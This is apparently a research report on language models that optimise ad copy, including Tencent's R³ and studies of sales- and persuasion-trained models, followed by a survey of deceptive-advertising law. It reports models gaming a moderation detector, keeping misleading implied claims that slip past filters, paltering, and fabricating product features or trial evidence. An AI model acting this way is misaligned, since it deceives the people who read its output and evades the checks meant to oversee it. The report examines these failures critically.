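R³, published in July 2026, works on advertisements that have failed moderation. Chen and colleagues at Tencent write that moderation rejects millions of advertisements a day, too many for people to repair by hand. The system extracts the speech and on-screen text from a rejected video, rewrites the offending sentences, and puts them back with new subtitles and a synthetic copy of the speaker's voice. The rest of the picture stays the same, so any claim the images imply would survive the rewrite.

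The team worked on four kinds of violation:

- **Quantitative claims** cite specific figures, as in "Our course has successfully helped 5,000 students pass the exam".
- **Absolute claims** present a product as indispensable, such as a cosmetic that is essential for every woman.
- **Superlative claims** use words such as "best" or "No.1".
- **Misleading exaggeration** distorts what the product does, as in "Use this cream and look 20 years younger instantly".

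To create training examples, Chen and colleagues at Tencent first asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite each advertisement. Where it failed, another procedure compared failed and successful attempts at the same advertisement, wrote down what had made the difference, and added these lessons to later prompts. The team trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, to imitate the results, and then improved it with reinforcement learning. The reward is:

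**λ₁ × format + λ₂ × compliance + compliance × (λ₃ × edits + λ₄ × coherence)**

- **Format** rewards output that the software can use, with every original sentence quoted exactly.
- **Compliance** is 1 if the platform's own violation detector passes the rewritten text, and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Edits** is 1 if the model changes no more than seven sentences, and falls towards 0 as it changes more.
- **Coherence** is the share of changed sentences that a judging model approves, both for fluency and for preserving the advertiser's message.

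The weights differ between the two training stages.

| | Format (λ₁) | Compliance (λ₂) | Edits (λ₃) | Coherence (λ₄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 0.3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stage 2 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In the first stage, the model is rewarded almost entirely for passing the detector, so it learns to make large changes. If the team penalised edits from the beginning, the model would make only tiny changes that don't fix the problem. The second stage then teaches it to keep more of the original.

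The reward also multiplies the last two terms by compliance, so the model gets no credit for preserving the message if its rewrite fails. In the second stage, passing rewrites score between 5 and 6, and failing ones score at most 0.1.

The algorithm compares eight rewrites of the same advertisement. If some pass and some fail, their relative scores depend almost entirely on the detector's verdict. If all eight pass, each gets the same 5 points, and the model learns mainly from differences in edits and coherence. Training then works much like the selection formula for sales, except that it favours the permitted text that best preserves the message.

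### What R³ achieved

The team tested R³ on about 1,000 advertisements that it had not seen in training.

| | Qwen3-8B, untrained for the task | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B, imitation only | R³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant, average | 50.3% | 77.1% | 82.6% | 85.5% |
| Compliant, misleading exaggeration | 31.1% | 66.0% | 69.8% | 76.2% |
| Coherent | 45.1% | 98.0% | 87.5% | 94.7% |
| Both compliant and coherent | 22.7% | 74.4% | 72.2% | 81.0% |

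Misleading exaggeration was the hardest violation to fix for every model. R³ fixed between 93% and 99% of the other three kinds. A model can often remove a superlative by deleting a single word, but an exaggerated promise may run through a whole sentence or script.

These scores come from much the same judges used to train the system. Gemini 3 Flash rated coherence in both training and testing. Chen and colleagues at Tencent don't say how compliance was judged in the test, but they mention no human reviewers, so it was probably by the detector used in training. If so, the 85.5% measures how often R³ satisfies a detector it was trained to satisfy.

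In a three-day live test, compliance was 86.5%, compared with 83.9% for the imitation-only version, and advertisers' adoption rate was 21% higher in relative terms. Tencent kept the actual adoption rates confidential, so the increase could be from 10% to 12.1% or from 50% to 60.5%. The adoption rate measures how often advertisers accepted the rewrite, not how viewers responded to it.

### Did it remove the claims or only the words?

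On a favourable interpretation, R³ removes a false claim and leaves an honest message. For example, "We are the No.1 education app" might become "We are an education app for exam revision", which still states the product's purpose. The rewriting prompt requires the removal of any suspicion of a violation. Another prompt lists changing "No.1" to "First Choice" as a rewrite that still fails, so the detector apparently catches at least some synonyms. It also recommends deleting words such as "Ultimate" instead of replacing them.

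One of the team's experiments also supports this interpretation. When they rewarded only compliance, 89.9% of the rewrites passed, compared with 85.5% for the finished system. Preserving the message therefore made passing harder, which would be surprising if swapping a few words were enough to pass. But the compliance-only version also changed about 11 sentences per advertisement instead of seven or eight, which gave it more chances to remove a forbidden word.

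The judging model's rubric supports a less favourable interpretation. A rewritten sentence gets full marks if it keeps the core marketing message and only replaces forbidden terms with "compliant synonyms", and no marks if it distorts the meaning or loses key product information. This works well when the message is honest and one word is at fault, but the rubric also rewards keeping a message that is itself the violation.

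In the face cream example, "Use this cream and watch the years fall away" keeps the promise of looking younger, while "Use this cream to moisturise your skin" drops it. If the detector passed both, the judge might well approve the first and reject the second for losing the selling point. With one sentence changed, the first version would then score half a point more than the second, and the second stage of training would push the model towards it.

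Rewriting can also make a claim harder to check. The claim that the exam course helped 5,000 students may be true, and a regulator could ask to see the records. If the ad instead says "Our course has helped so many students pass", readers come away with much the same belief, but the regulator has no figure to check.

The published results can't show which interpretation is closer to the truth. Advertisers would welcome a rewrite that kept their message whether or not the message was honest, so the higher adoption rate fits both. There is also no evidence that R³ misled viewers. Testing for that would require showing the original video to one group and the rewritten one to another, then asking both what the product does.

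Chen and colleagues at Tencent acknowledge that they optimised the system against one moderation system and a fixed set of rules, so it may adapt slowly when the rules change. A model trained this way could also learn the detector's blind spots, which makes R³ relevant to testing claim filters. A second detector not used in training would give a fairer estimate of how many rewrites actually comply.

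## Does copy become more misleading when it is optimised?

In simulations, copy usually does become more misleading when it is optimised, but the measured rise for sales copy is small, and much of the evidence concerns fabrication. To test whether optimising for sales favours misleading copy, researchers need to compare a generator before and after training, using a judge that is separate from the reward. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) makes this comparison for political statements, social media posts and sales pitches.

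### A simulated shop

El and Zou, of Stanford University, used Amazon descriptions of electronic products, 1,024 for training and 1,024 for testing. For each product, a language model wrote competing one-paragraph pitches, with an instruction to stay true to the description. Twenty simulated customers then each chose which pitch to buy from. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all of them, using short biographies of characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The customers apparently saw only the pitches, so they could not check them against the description.

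The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the pitch that most customers chose. Text feedback also trains it to predict the customers' comments. The researchers then used a larger model, GPT-4o, to check the test pitches for misrepresentation.

| Model | Training | Share of choices won against the untrained model | Flagged before | Flagged after | Relative rise |
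|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |
| Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |

El and Zou write in their abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% is an excess win rate, meaning that the trained Llama won 56.3% of choices against its untrained self, compared with 50% in an even contest. Total sales could not rise, because each customer had to buy one of the two products. The two figures also seem to come from different training methods. The Llama version that won 56.3% had only 5.7% more flagged pitches, while the version with 14.0% more won 55.9%.

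The 14.0% rise is about three more flagged pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times. The percentages work out to 18, 26 and 26 flagged pitches for the untrained Llama, and 28, 26 and 26 for the version trained with text feedback, so the whole difference comes from the first check.

Under rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation rose more consistently for Qwen, from about nine flagged pitches to 15, and every check after training flagged more pitches than any check before training. But Qwen's win rate hardly changed, so this clearer rise in misrepresentation came without a gain in sales.

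El and Zou have better evidence from a second set of simulated customers, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. These customers chose pitches from Llama trained on text feedback 57.1% of the time, and the flagged share of its pitches rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, or about 12 more pitches. The results of the three checks before training did not overlap with those of the three after. Across both sets of customers, the flagged share rose in all eight sales comparisons, although several rises were smaller than the variation between checks.

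### What made the trained pitches sell?

Even if every customer had chosen every flagged pitch, those pitches would account for only about 1.3 of the 5.9 percentage points that Llama gained from text feedback. The rest of the gain came from pitches that GPT-4o passed, which may have been better written or may have misled readers in ways that GPT-4o missed.

GPT-4o could easily have missed some misleading pitches. El and Zou asked it whether a pitch directly or indirectly recommended, justified or minimised conduct that would probably be unfair or deceptive. That wording suits advice about breaking the law better than an advertisement that might itself mislead, and it doesn't cover what a shopper would conclude. When people checked 20 sales pitches, they agreed with GPT-4o on 18. But GPT-4o had judged only ten of the 20 free of misrepresentation, which is too few to measure rare misses. If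 one in 50 of the pitches it passed was misleading, or about 20 in the whole set, a sample of ten would contain none of them about four times in five.

El and Zou also asked 38 people which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy. Each of the 49 pairs had one description that Llama wrote before training with text feedback and one that it wrote after. Participants preferred the trained model's copy in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the training made copy more appealing to real readers, but the result is less certain than the reported statistics suggest, because El and Zou treated the choices as independent even though the same people and pitches recur.

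The human test doesn't show that deception caused the preference. At a rate of 2.6%, GPT-4o would have flagged only one or two of the 49 trained pitches, and nobody asked the participants what they believed about the products.

### "High-quality materials"

One of El and Zou's examples, a pitch for a Garmin watch case, comes closer to implication. The untrained model's pitch did not mention the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch described the case as "made from high-quality materials", and after text feedback it mentioned "soft and flexible silicone". The original description did not mention silicone, so that detail counts as fabrication.

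El and Zou call "high-quality materials" a grey area because the phrase isn't demonstrably false but could inflate buyers' expectations. Some readers would dismiss it as puffery. Others would infer that the case lasts longer or protects better than cheaper ones, though neither claim appears in the pitch.

A strict entailment check might still reject the phrase, because the description contains nothing about quality. The Garmin example therefore shows a move towards implied claims, but the phrase would not necessarily get past a filter.

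It is also a single example, and El and Zou don't report how many flagged pitches resembled it and how many invented a fact. A finer coding scheme could separate the two kinds. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) has separate codes for book descriptions that use emotional or exaggerated language, that add plausible but unverifiable praise, and that contradict the catalogue.

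### True statements that mislead

*Machine Bullshit* provides more direct evidence on implication because Liang and colleagues counted paltering separately from unsupported claims. In their simulated marketplace, a shopper sees the prices of three products and asks a shop's chatbot about a feature. The chatbot has a table of features that is sometimes incomplete. The researchers compared Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that evaluators rate highly. Here the ratings measured the shopper's immediate satisfaction.

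Paltering rose by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. The researchers then estimated how each was associated with a score for how well shoppers' choices served them. Paltering was associated with a score 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower after it. The drop associated with unverified claims hardly changed, from 0.58 to 0.53. Paltering had become the more harmful of the two, which is worrying because an entailment check is better suited to catching unsupported claims than paltering.

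The estimates are correlations, though. A chatbot may be most likely to mislead with true statements when none of the products suits the shopper. If so, part of the bad outcome would have happened anyway.

Fabrication also rose sharply after training. When the table did not say whether the cheapest product had the feature that the shopper wanted, the rate at which Llama-3-8B claimed that it did rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Liang and colleagues found that the model had become less likely to report the facts, though not much worse at identifying them.

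One exchange falls between empty rhetoric and paltering. A shopper asked for a television with an OLED screen, a type known for deep blacks. The table did not specify the screen type of two of the televisions, and the model's answer before training made this clear. Its answer after training was that those two could "potentially" deliver deeper blacks, more vibrant colours and a wider viewing angle. This did not claim that either had an OLED screen, but the shopper could easily take it as a yes. Liang and colleagues classed the answer as empty rhetoric, so their count of paltering may leave out some implied claims.

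The labels are uncertain. OpenAI's o3-mini assigned them and matched the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but the raters agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would produce. The rise was also smaller in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios involving 100 kinds of assistant, where paltering increased by only 7.9%. Optimising for satisfaction also differs from optimising for sales, because a shop could please a customer by honestly recommending that she buy elsewhere, which a conversion reward would discourage.

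### Training on belief itself

A conversion reward counts a belief only if it leads to a purchase. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded the change in belief directly in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey, with a small Qwen model playing the prosecutor from a fixed list of evidence. A larger Qwen model played a juror and reported the probability of conviction after each of three arguments. The reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability.

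The researchers separated fabrication, which is inventing evidence that was not on the list, from misrepresentation, which is distorting evidence that was. Both became much more common after training. Against a juror who began at 10%, the prosecutor invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six after it. Misrepresentation is closer to misleading implication, but it can also include plainly false accounts of the evidence, which an entailment check could catch.

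Misrepresentation and fabrication were among the tactics most strongly associated with a larger change in belief, but so were several acceptable tactics, including logical argument. The reward did not depend on which kind of tactic the model used, so the model could learn whichever was easiest.

Training models only on trials made them invent substantially more claims in a separate task, where a seller persuades a buyer to view a house. It also made them worse at recognising fabricated claims as unsupported, so a company would be unwise to let an optimised generator check its own copy.

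### Asking for sales in the prompt

Companies can also optimise for sales without training a model, by asking for sales in the prompt. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in two studies covering 1,296 shopping website components, such as shopping carts and membership forms, that language models had coded. Four designers labelled deceptive designs, which are features that steer users towards actions that benefit the company at the user's expense.

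The first study covered 1,080 components from four models, and 55.8% contained at least one deceptive design. The rate was 52.5% when the prompt stated no priority and 68.3% when it listed business goals such as maximising revenue and the conversion rate, a statistically significant increase. A prompt listing usability goals lowered the rate to 46.7%, but that difference could be due to chance.

The second study tried three prompts meant to reduce deception, on 216 components from two of the models. The comparable baseline was 54.2%.

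| Prompt | Components with a deceptive design |
|---|---|
| Avoid deceptive or manipulative designs | 48.6% |
| Six rules defining deceptive design | 45.8% |
| Twelve rules based on human values, such as trust and privacy | 38.9% |

Chen and colleagues call the values prompt the most effective, but the differences between the conditions were not statistically significant. Nearly all of the apparent improvement came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, while DeepSeek-V3 barely changed.

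The largest group of these designs used colour to influence users, for instance a red button meant to create urgency, and the next largest left out information such as a privacy policy. Most of the designs were neither fabrications nor implied claims. The designers also considered the models' written explanations of their choices, which could reveal a persuasive purpose that the design alone did not. A stricter definition would probably have produced a much lower total.

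A few of the designs resembled half-truths. In 24 cases, typically product lists, a component showed high ratings without the number of reviewers, so a shopper might assume that many people had rated the product. But the models had no product record and had to invent the text, so the study can't measure how often they departed from the facts.

Prompts that create a conflict of interest can also affect wording. In *Machine Bullshit*, telling GPT-4o mini to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests raised paltering by 9.7% and unverified claims by 26.1%, without further training.

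### Authority and scarcity

An optimised generator might favour some kinds of appeal more than others. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) compared human-made and AI-made advertisements for a fictional phone. They showed each of 800 Americans one pair of advertisements that used the same kind of appeal. When the advertisements appealed to authority, such as expert endorsement, 63.0% preferred the AI-made one. When they appealed to scarcity, such as limited availability, 51.5% did, which is not significantly different from an even split.

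Meguellati and colleagues suggest that shoppers recognise and resist overt pressure to buy, whether a person or software wrote it. That is plausible, but their test can't show it, because both advertisements used scarcity. The advertisements would also have tied if scarcity were effective and people and software used it equally well. The result therefore gives no reason to think that optimising copy for sales would avoid lines like "412 left".

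The result for authority suggests how a cue could influence people without a stated claim. One participant said the look of an AI-made advertisement brought to mind "a professor's lecture room". Such a setting can imply expert approval even when the text mentions no expert, much as the doctor's photograph in the supplement advertisement might have. But the study tested each appeal with only one pair of advertisements, which differed in both images and text, so the preference may have had little to do with authority. The study measured which advertisement people liked, not whether it misled them, and the researchers did not optimise the copy for sales.

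### No test with a filter in place

None of these experiments put a claim filter between the generator and the reward. They show that optimisation can increase fabrication when nothing blocks it, and *Machine Bullshit* gives fairly good evidence that paltering can increase as well. It is still a prediction that a model would shift to implied claims once a filter had removed the fabrications.

A search of research preprints posted since November 2025 found no study that measured how misleading filtered copy becomes in a live campaign. Older papers, the trade press or companies' unpublished tests could contain one.

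## What does the law mean by an advertisement's net impression?

"Net impression" is the American legal term for what an advertisement as a whole is likely to make people believe. Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union all judge advertisements by this overall message. Claim filters usually test statements one at a time, so an advertisement can pass every filter and still be illegal.

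### The FTC's test

The FTC explained its approach in 1983, in a letter to a congressional committee. It considers an advertisement deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- It makes a claim, or leaves something out, in a way that is likely to mislead.
- It is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
- The claim or omission is material, which means that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

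The FTC doesn't have to find a shopper whom the advertisement misled. An omission counts as deceptive if the missing information would have stopped the rest of the advertisement from misleading people, but sellers don't have to volunteer every fact buyers might find useful.

The reasonable consumer standard protects sellers from far-fetched interpretations. The letter quotes an earlier decision that a baker is not at fault if some people believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If an advertisement targets a particular group, however, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group, such as a terminally ill person reading about a cure. Suppose the magnesium company showed "30 servings, 30 evenings" only to people who had searched for help with insomnia. The FTC would consider how those people understood the phrase, and they would probably be quicker than most to see a promise of sleep.

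If an advertisement has several reasonable interpretations and one of them is false, the seller is liable for it even if the others are true. In a later summary, the FTC described this as a duty to substantiate every reasonable interpretation. The company therefore wouldn't be helped by the fact that some shoppers take "412 left" as a plain stock count.

The FTC presumes that some claims are material, including express claims, implied claims the seller intended, and claims about health, safety, cost or how well a product works. For other claims, it may ask for evidence, such as a survey or a higher price than that of a similar product without the advertised feature. The magnesium company's sleep claim would be presumed material without such evidence.

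The policy is more lenient towards cheap, frequently bought products that consumers can easily evaluate. The FTC looks closely before it brings a deception case over one, because a seller who wants repeat business has little reason to mislead. That reasoning wouldn't help the magnesium company, because buyers can't easily check its sleep claim.

### The whole advertisement

In the 1983 letter, the FTC undertakes to examine "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". An entailment check examines only the tiles.

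According to the appeal court's opinion, published by FindLaw, advertisements for Doan's, a range of painkillers, claimed that it was particularly effective for back pain and that it contained an ingredient not found in other over-the-counter painkillers. The FTC accepted that each claim was literally true, but found the advertisements deceptive because together the claims implied that the ingredient made Doan's better than its rivals at relieving back pain. An automated filter that checked the truth of each statement separately would have passed both claims.

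A seller can't avoid the rules on a defined term by choosing a synonym. US food-labelling rules specify how much fibre a food must contain to be labelled "high" in fibre. In its statement on food advertising, the FTC warns that "packed with" or "lots of" fibre could convey the same claim to some reasonable consumers. A filter that checked only for the word "high" would miss both phrases.

Disclaimers often fail for a similar reason. The FTC points out that reasonable consumers may glance only at a headline, so accurate text below it may not correct a false impression. Small print may not correct it either, and a seller who attracts customers by deception may break the law even if those customers learn the truth before they buy. A footnote under the sleeping woman reading "not tested for sleep" would cancel the implicature in Grice's sense, but it would barely change the net impression if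 most shoppers never saw it.

### Five ounces of milk

The FTC first looks at the advertisement itself to establish what it implies. If the FTC can't tell with confidence, it turns to outside evidence, such as a consumer survey or expert opinion. In *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit considered whether the FTC can find an implied claim without such evidence.

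In the early 1980s, Kraft was losing customers for its processed cheese slices to cheaper imitations. It responded with advertisements about the five ounces of milk that go into each slice. In one, a mother considers buying imitation slices, which "use hardly any milk", but decides against it. She says Kraft "has five ounces per slice" and adds, "So her little bones get calcium they need to grow." The advertisement shows milk filling a glass to a five-ounce mark.

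Kraft did use five ounces of milk per slice, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. Most imitation slices contained about as much calcium as Kraft's. The FTC found two implied claims, both false:

- A slice contains as much calcium as five ounces of milk.
- Kraft slices contain more calcium than most imitation slices.

It attributed the calcium claim to the word "has", the repetition of "five ounces", the word "so" linking milk to calcium, and the picture of the glass. It attributed the superiority claim to the comparison with imitation slices and to a picture of a nearly empty glass followed by a full one.

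A strict entailment check might have flagged "has five ounces per slice", since a slice weighed only three-quarters of an ounce. In January 1986 Kraft changed "has" to "is made from", which was true and would have passed the check. In March 1987, near the end of the campaign, Kraft added small text stating that a slice has 70% of the calcium in five ounces of milk. The judge who first heard the case for the FTC found the new wording confusing and the small text inconspicuous, and decided that neither removed the false impression.

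On appeal, Kraft mainly argued that the FTC should have to produce a survey or similar evidence whenever it alleges an implied claim. Kraft said consumers' inferences depend on their backgrounds and experience, so five commissioners can't guess them. The commissioners also read the advertisements already knowing from the complaint which claims to look for. This is a fair point, and resembles Johar's worry about leading survey questions.

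The court disagreed. Implied claims range from the obvious to the barely discernible, and the court held that the FTC may rely on its own analysis if a claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement. But the judges found Kraft's policy argument compelling and suggested that the FTC settle on a consistent survey method so that advertisers would know what to expect. *The FTC's Reliance on Extrinsic Evidence in Cases of Deceptive Advertising* (Stolle, 1995) proposed that the FTC clarify its position through interpretive rulemaking.

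The decision is therefore better evidence of the FTC's powers than of what shoppers believed. A survey Kraft commissioned found that very few people noticed the alleged claims, though the FTC criticised its methods. The FTC had also shown some restraint by overruling the first judge's finding that a second advertisement claimed superiority too. That advertisement, set at a school photograph, mentioned milk and calcium but not imitation slices. The FTC reasoned that it prompted no comparison and that the outside evidence didn't support one.

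### Sales as evidence

Kraft also argued that the claims weren't material. In its own survey, only 1.7% of respondents said they would stop buying the slices if they learned about the lost calcium. The FTC relied instead on a finding that 71% considered calcium very or extremely important in their decision to buy, and on how Kraft had behaved. A television network, a consumer group and Kraft's own advertising agency had raised concerns about the copy. A senior executive nevertheless recommended leaving it unchanged, because sales of the slices were growing for the first time in four years and the copy was a large part of the reason.

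The FTC inferred that Kraft thought the calcium claim sold cheese, and the Seventh Circuit found that inference reasonable. A Kraft executive had kept the wording because it sold, and that reason became evidence against the company. Optimising copy with a conversion reward automatically keeps wording that sells in the same way.

Kraft replied that the advertisements as a whole, not the implied claims, had raised sales. A company that optimises its copy might find this harder to argue. If its live test showed that "30 evenings" outsold "30 days" with nothing else changed, its own records would be evidence that the wording affected what people bought.

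The FTC still allowed Kraft to advertise milk and calcium. The court suggested that Kraft could say each slice has the calcium equivalent of 3.5 ounces of milk. A claim filter could easily enforce that wording once someone had worked out what the old wording implied.

### Pomegranates and medical symbols

The D.C. Circuit's *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) concerned a seller of pomegranate juice and supplements. The FTC found that 36 of the company's advertisements and other promotional materials implied that its products could treat, prevent or reduce the risk of heart disease, prostate cancer or erectile dysfunction. The FTC's test was whether "at least a significant minority of reasonable consumers" would probably interpret each one that way, so the law can treat an advertisement as making a claim even if most readers don't notice it.

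American law distinguishes a claim that a product works (an efficacy claim) from a claim that science has shown that it works (an establishment claim). The FTC found that 34 of the 36 POM ads made both. They presented study results as conclusive, used medical symbols, and cited journals and the large sums POM had spent on research. The magnesium company's picture of a sleeping woman implies that the powder works. Replacing her with a doctor holding a chart would probably imply that somebody had proved it.

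POM's advertisements contained qualifications. One from 2010 called the studies "preliminary" or "initial" and their results "promising". The FTC decided that one or two such adjectives did not change the net impression when the results sounded wholly positive, and that "promising" was itself praise. It might have decided differently if the advertisements had stated that the evidence was inconclusive.

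Some of POM's copy reported a real result. In a study with 19 patients, a measure of arterial plaque fell by up to 30% in those who drank the juice for a year. Two larger trials, with 73 and 289 patients, then found no significant difference between the juice and a placebo on that measure, but POM kept advertising the 30% figure without mentioning the later trials. An entailment check would have passed the figure if the product record contained only the first study, because the check can't detect a misleading omission when the omitted fact is also missing from the record.

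The court agreed with the FTC that POM needed at least one randomised controlled trial in people to support its disease claims, but rejected a blanket requirement for two. A seller with weaker evidence can make a weaker claim if an effective disclaimer explains the limits of the research.

The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (December 2022) builds on this case. As a general rule, it calls for randomised controlled trials in people to support health claims. It also says that vague qualifiers such as "may" and "helps" are unlikely to be adequate, which fits Harris's findings on hedged verbs. The wording "can help you drift off" would therefore be unlikely to make up for a lack of evidence that the powder improves sleep.

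### When a competitor sues

Competitors, but not consumers, can sue over false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law that also covers trademarks. Beebe (2018) explains in *Trademark Law* that courts sort these cases into three categories, which differ mainly in how the competitor proves what the advertisement conveyed.

| Category | Example | Proof of the message |
|---|---|---|
| Literal falsity | A cartoon goldfish in a rival's food bag, which is leaking fast | The advertisement itself |
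| Falsity by necessary implication | "Settling for cable would be illogical", in a commercial about picture quality | The advertisement in context |
| Implied falsity | Painkiller advertisements that seem to promise better relief from all pain | Usually a consumer survey |

The goldfish appeared in advertisements by Clorox, which makes Glad bags. When testers filled the rival Ziploc bags with water and held them upside down, more than a third didn't leak at all, and only about one in ten leaked as fast as the first commercials showed. A revised commercial showed the bag only briefly, and Clorox argued that it depicted a slower leak. The court still found that the images alone made the commercial literally false, because every view of the bag showed a large drop forming and falling.

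The line about cable came from William Shatner, playing Captain Kirk in a commercial for the satellite company DIRECTV. He had just praised the clarity of its high-definition picture, although cable's was equally good. DIRECTV pointed out that the line mentioned neither high definition nor picture quality. The court ruled that an advertisement is literally false if its words or images, taken in context, necessarily and unambiguously imply something false.

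The third category covers messages with more than one reasonable interpretation. Advertisements for the painkiller Anacin claimed that it reduced inflammation, unlike its rivals, and repeatedly referred to pain. They could have meant that Anacin worked better on pain in general or only on certain kinds, so the court looked at surveys of how consumers had reacted. "Why settle for less?" would probably also need a survey, because it could mean that rival powders contain less magnesium or only that they are worse in some unspecified way.

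A competitor may therefore need a survey to prove an implied claim that the FTC could find by reading the advertisement. The Seventh Circuit justified the difference by pointing to the FTC's greater experience with deceptive advertising, and noted that not all courts require a survey.

### The average consumer in Britain and the EU

EU law has a similar test in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The directive covers advertising whose overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer, even if the information is factually correct. The advertising must also be likely to change a decision, such as whether to buy. The average consumer is assumed to be reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Courts and regulators have to use their own judgement when applying this standard because, according to the directive's preamble, it is not a statistical test.

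Britain kept much the same test after it left the EU, and the test is now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act's consumer-protection rules took effect in April 2025 and allow the Competition and Markets Authority to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. The ASA separately applies CAP's advertising code, and in its weight-loss rulings it likewise relied on its own view of what consumers would understand.

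European courts also doubt that small print can always correct a misleading picture. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered a German fruit tea whose box showed raspberries and vanilla flowers, although the tea contained neither. The court held that even a correct and complete list of ingredients might not dispel the impression created by the rest of the box. The case fell under food-labelling law, but the reasoning is close to the FTC's.

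The EU and Britain also ban some practices regardless of what the average consumer would think. One is rushing people into a decision by falsely stating that a product will be available only for a very limited time. "412 left" doesn't state a time limit, so the magnesium company could probably avoid this ban, but it would still have to defend its copy under the general test.

Directive 2024/825 adds several bans on environmental claims, which EU member states must apply from 27 September 2026. Companies may not make a generic claim such as "eco-friendly" unless they can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. They may not claim that a product has a neutral effect on the climate if the claim depends on offsetting its emissions. A claim about a whole product is also illegal if it is true of only one part.

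The directive's definition of an environmental claim includes images, brand names and anything that implies a benefit to the environment, but its ban on generic claims covers only written and spoken ones. A filter could therefore catch "eco-friendly" with a word list, but someone would still need to judge the overall presentation if a green leaf appeared beside the text.

### China's ban on superlatives

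Article 9 of China's Advertising Law is much closer to a word list. It bans "national-level", "highest-level", "best" and similar terms, with fines of 200,000 to 1 million yuan. "We have the best pizza in the world" would probably be puffery under American law, but in China it would risk a fine, even though few readers would take it literally.

Such a rule is fairly easy to automate, because a company can check for the word "best" without knowing what anyone believes. "Why settle for less?" contains no superlative, but it could still imply that the powder is better than its rivals, and do so more persuasively than a boast would. Chinese law covers such cases with a separate, general ban on misleading advertising.

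Even the superlatives rule takes some judgement to apply, because it covers "similar" terms without listing them. In 2023 China's market regulator issued guidance that exempts some uses, such as a company describing its aspirations or comparing its own products with one another.

### Who answers for machine-written copy?

The ASA applies the advertising code to advertisements regardless of how companies produce them, and considers the advertiser primarily responsible even if software generated or distributed the whole campaign.

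American law reaches a similar result without a special rule for software. According to the report of the D.C. Circuit decision, the standard is strict liability when the FTC seeks only an order to stop, not money, and people who spread false advertising unwittingly are not exempt. A company couldn't avoid such an order by showing that nobody knew why "30 evenings" sold so well.

Managers can also be personally liable. POM's president had joined meetings about advertising, edited copy and managed the marketing team, and the court upheld the finding against him even though he didn't have the final say. A manager who sets up an automated system might never see a particular advertisement but would still have the authority to decide what the system publishes. The POM case doesn't settle whether that authority would be enough by itself.

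Automation could make a seller's intent harder to prove. The FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it, and that an intended implied claim is material. When software optimising for sales finds the wording by trial and error, the seller may not have intended the claim. The FTC would then have to rely on the advertisement itself or on outside evidence. This matters less for health claims, which are presumed material anyway, and the company's test results might provide some of the missing evidence.

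### Is net impression too vague to automate?

Judge Manion, who agreed with the result in Kraft, worried that advertisers can't predict how the FTC will interpret an advertisement. They might pay for a survey that finds no implied claim, and the FTC might still find one. Cautious companies might then publish advertisements that tell consumers very little. Programmers of claim filters face the same difficulty, because software can't reliably apply a standard if the people responsible for that standard disagree about what it prohibits.

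POM gives this objection some support. The judge who first heard the case found unsupported disease claims in 19 advertisements and promotional items, while the FTC found them in 36. They therefore disagreed about 17 of the 43 items in the complaint. Both had studied the same material in detail, so a model trained on such verdicts would learn from inconsistent examples.

Some implied claims are harder to detect than others. Many are near the obvious end of the range that the court described in Kraft, and a filter that caught only those would still be useful. The FTC also explains its reasoning, which a checker could turn into questions, such as whether the copy puts an ingredient next to a benefit, compares the product with a rival, or uses a picture that suggests a result.

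Checking for individual features wouldn't settle whether an advertisement implies a claim. Kraft argued that its school photograph advertisement contained only one of the four features that had conveyed the calcium claim in its other commercial. The Seventh Circuit still upheld the finding that the advertisement made the claim, because the features were not a checklist. Software that only counted cues would miss some implied claims and flag claims that an advertisement doesn't make.

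Net impression is also partly a question of fact, since a company can survey readers to estimate how many infer a particular claim. Neither the 1983 letter nor the POM decision specifies what percentage counts as a "significant minority", so the company would have to choose its own threshold, and a regulator might choose a lower one. The objection is therefore strong against software that would declare an advertisement lawful, but much weaker if the software selects advertisements for a person to review.

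## How can a net impression be measured before copy runs?

The usual method is a copy test, a survey of what readers infer from an advertisement. American companies and regulators have argued over these surveys for decades, so the case reports explain in detail what makes one convincing. But according to the FTC's *Building a Record on Advertising Meaning and Substantiation* (2002), reading the advertisement is enough to establish the implied claims in the vast majority of cases. The magnesium company could reject "Stop lying awake. Take magnesium." just by reading it. A copy test is more useful for a line like "30 servings, 30 evenings", where sensible people might disagree about what readers infer.

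### From the sample to the questions

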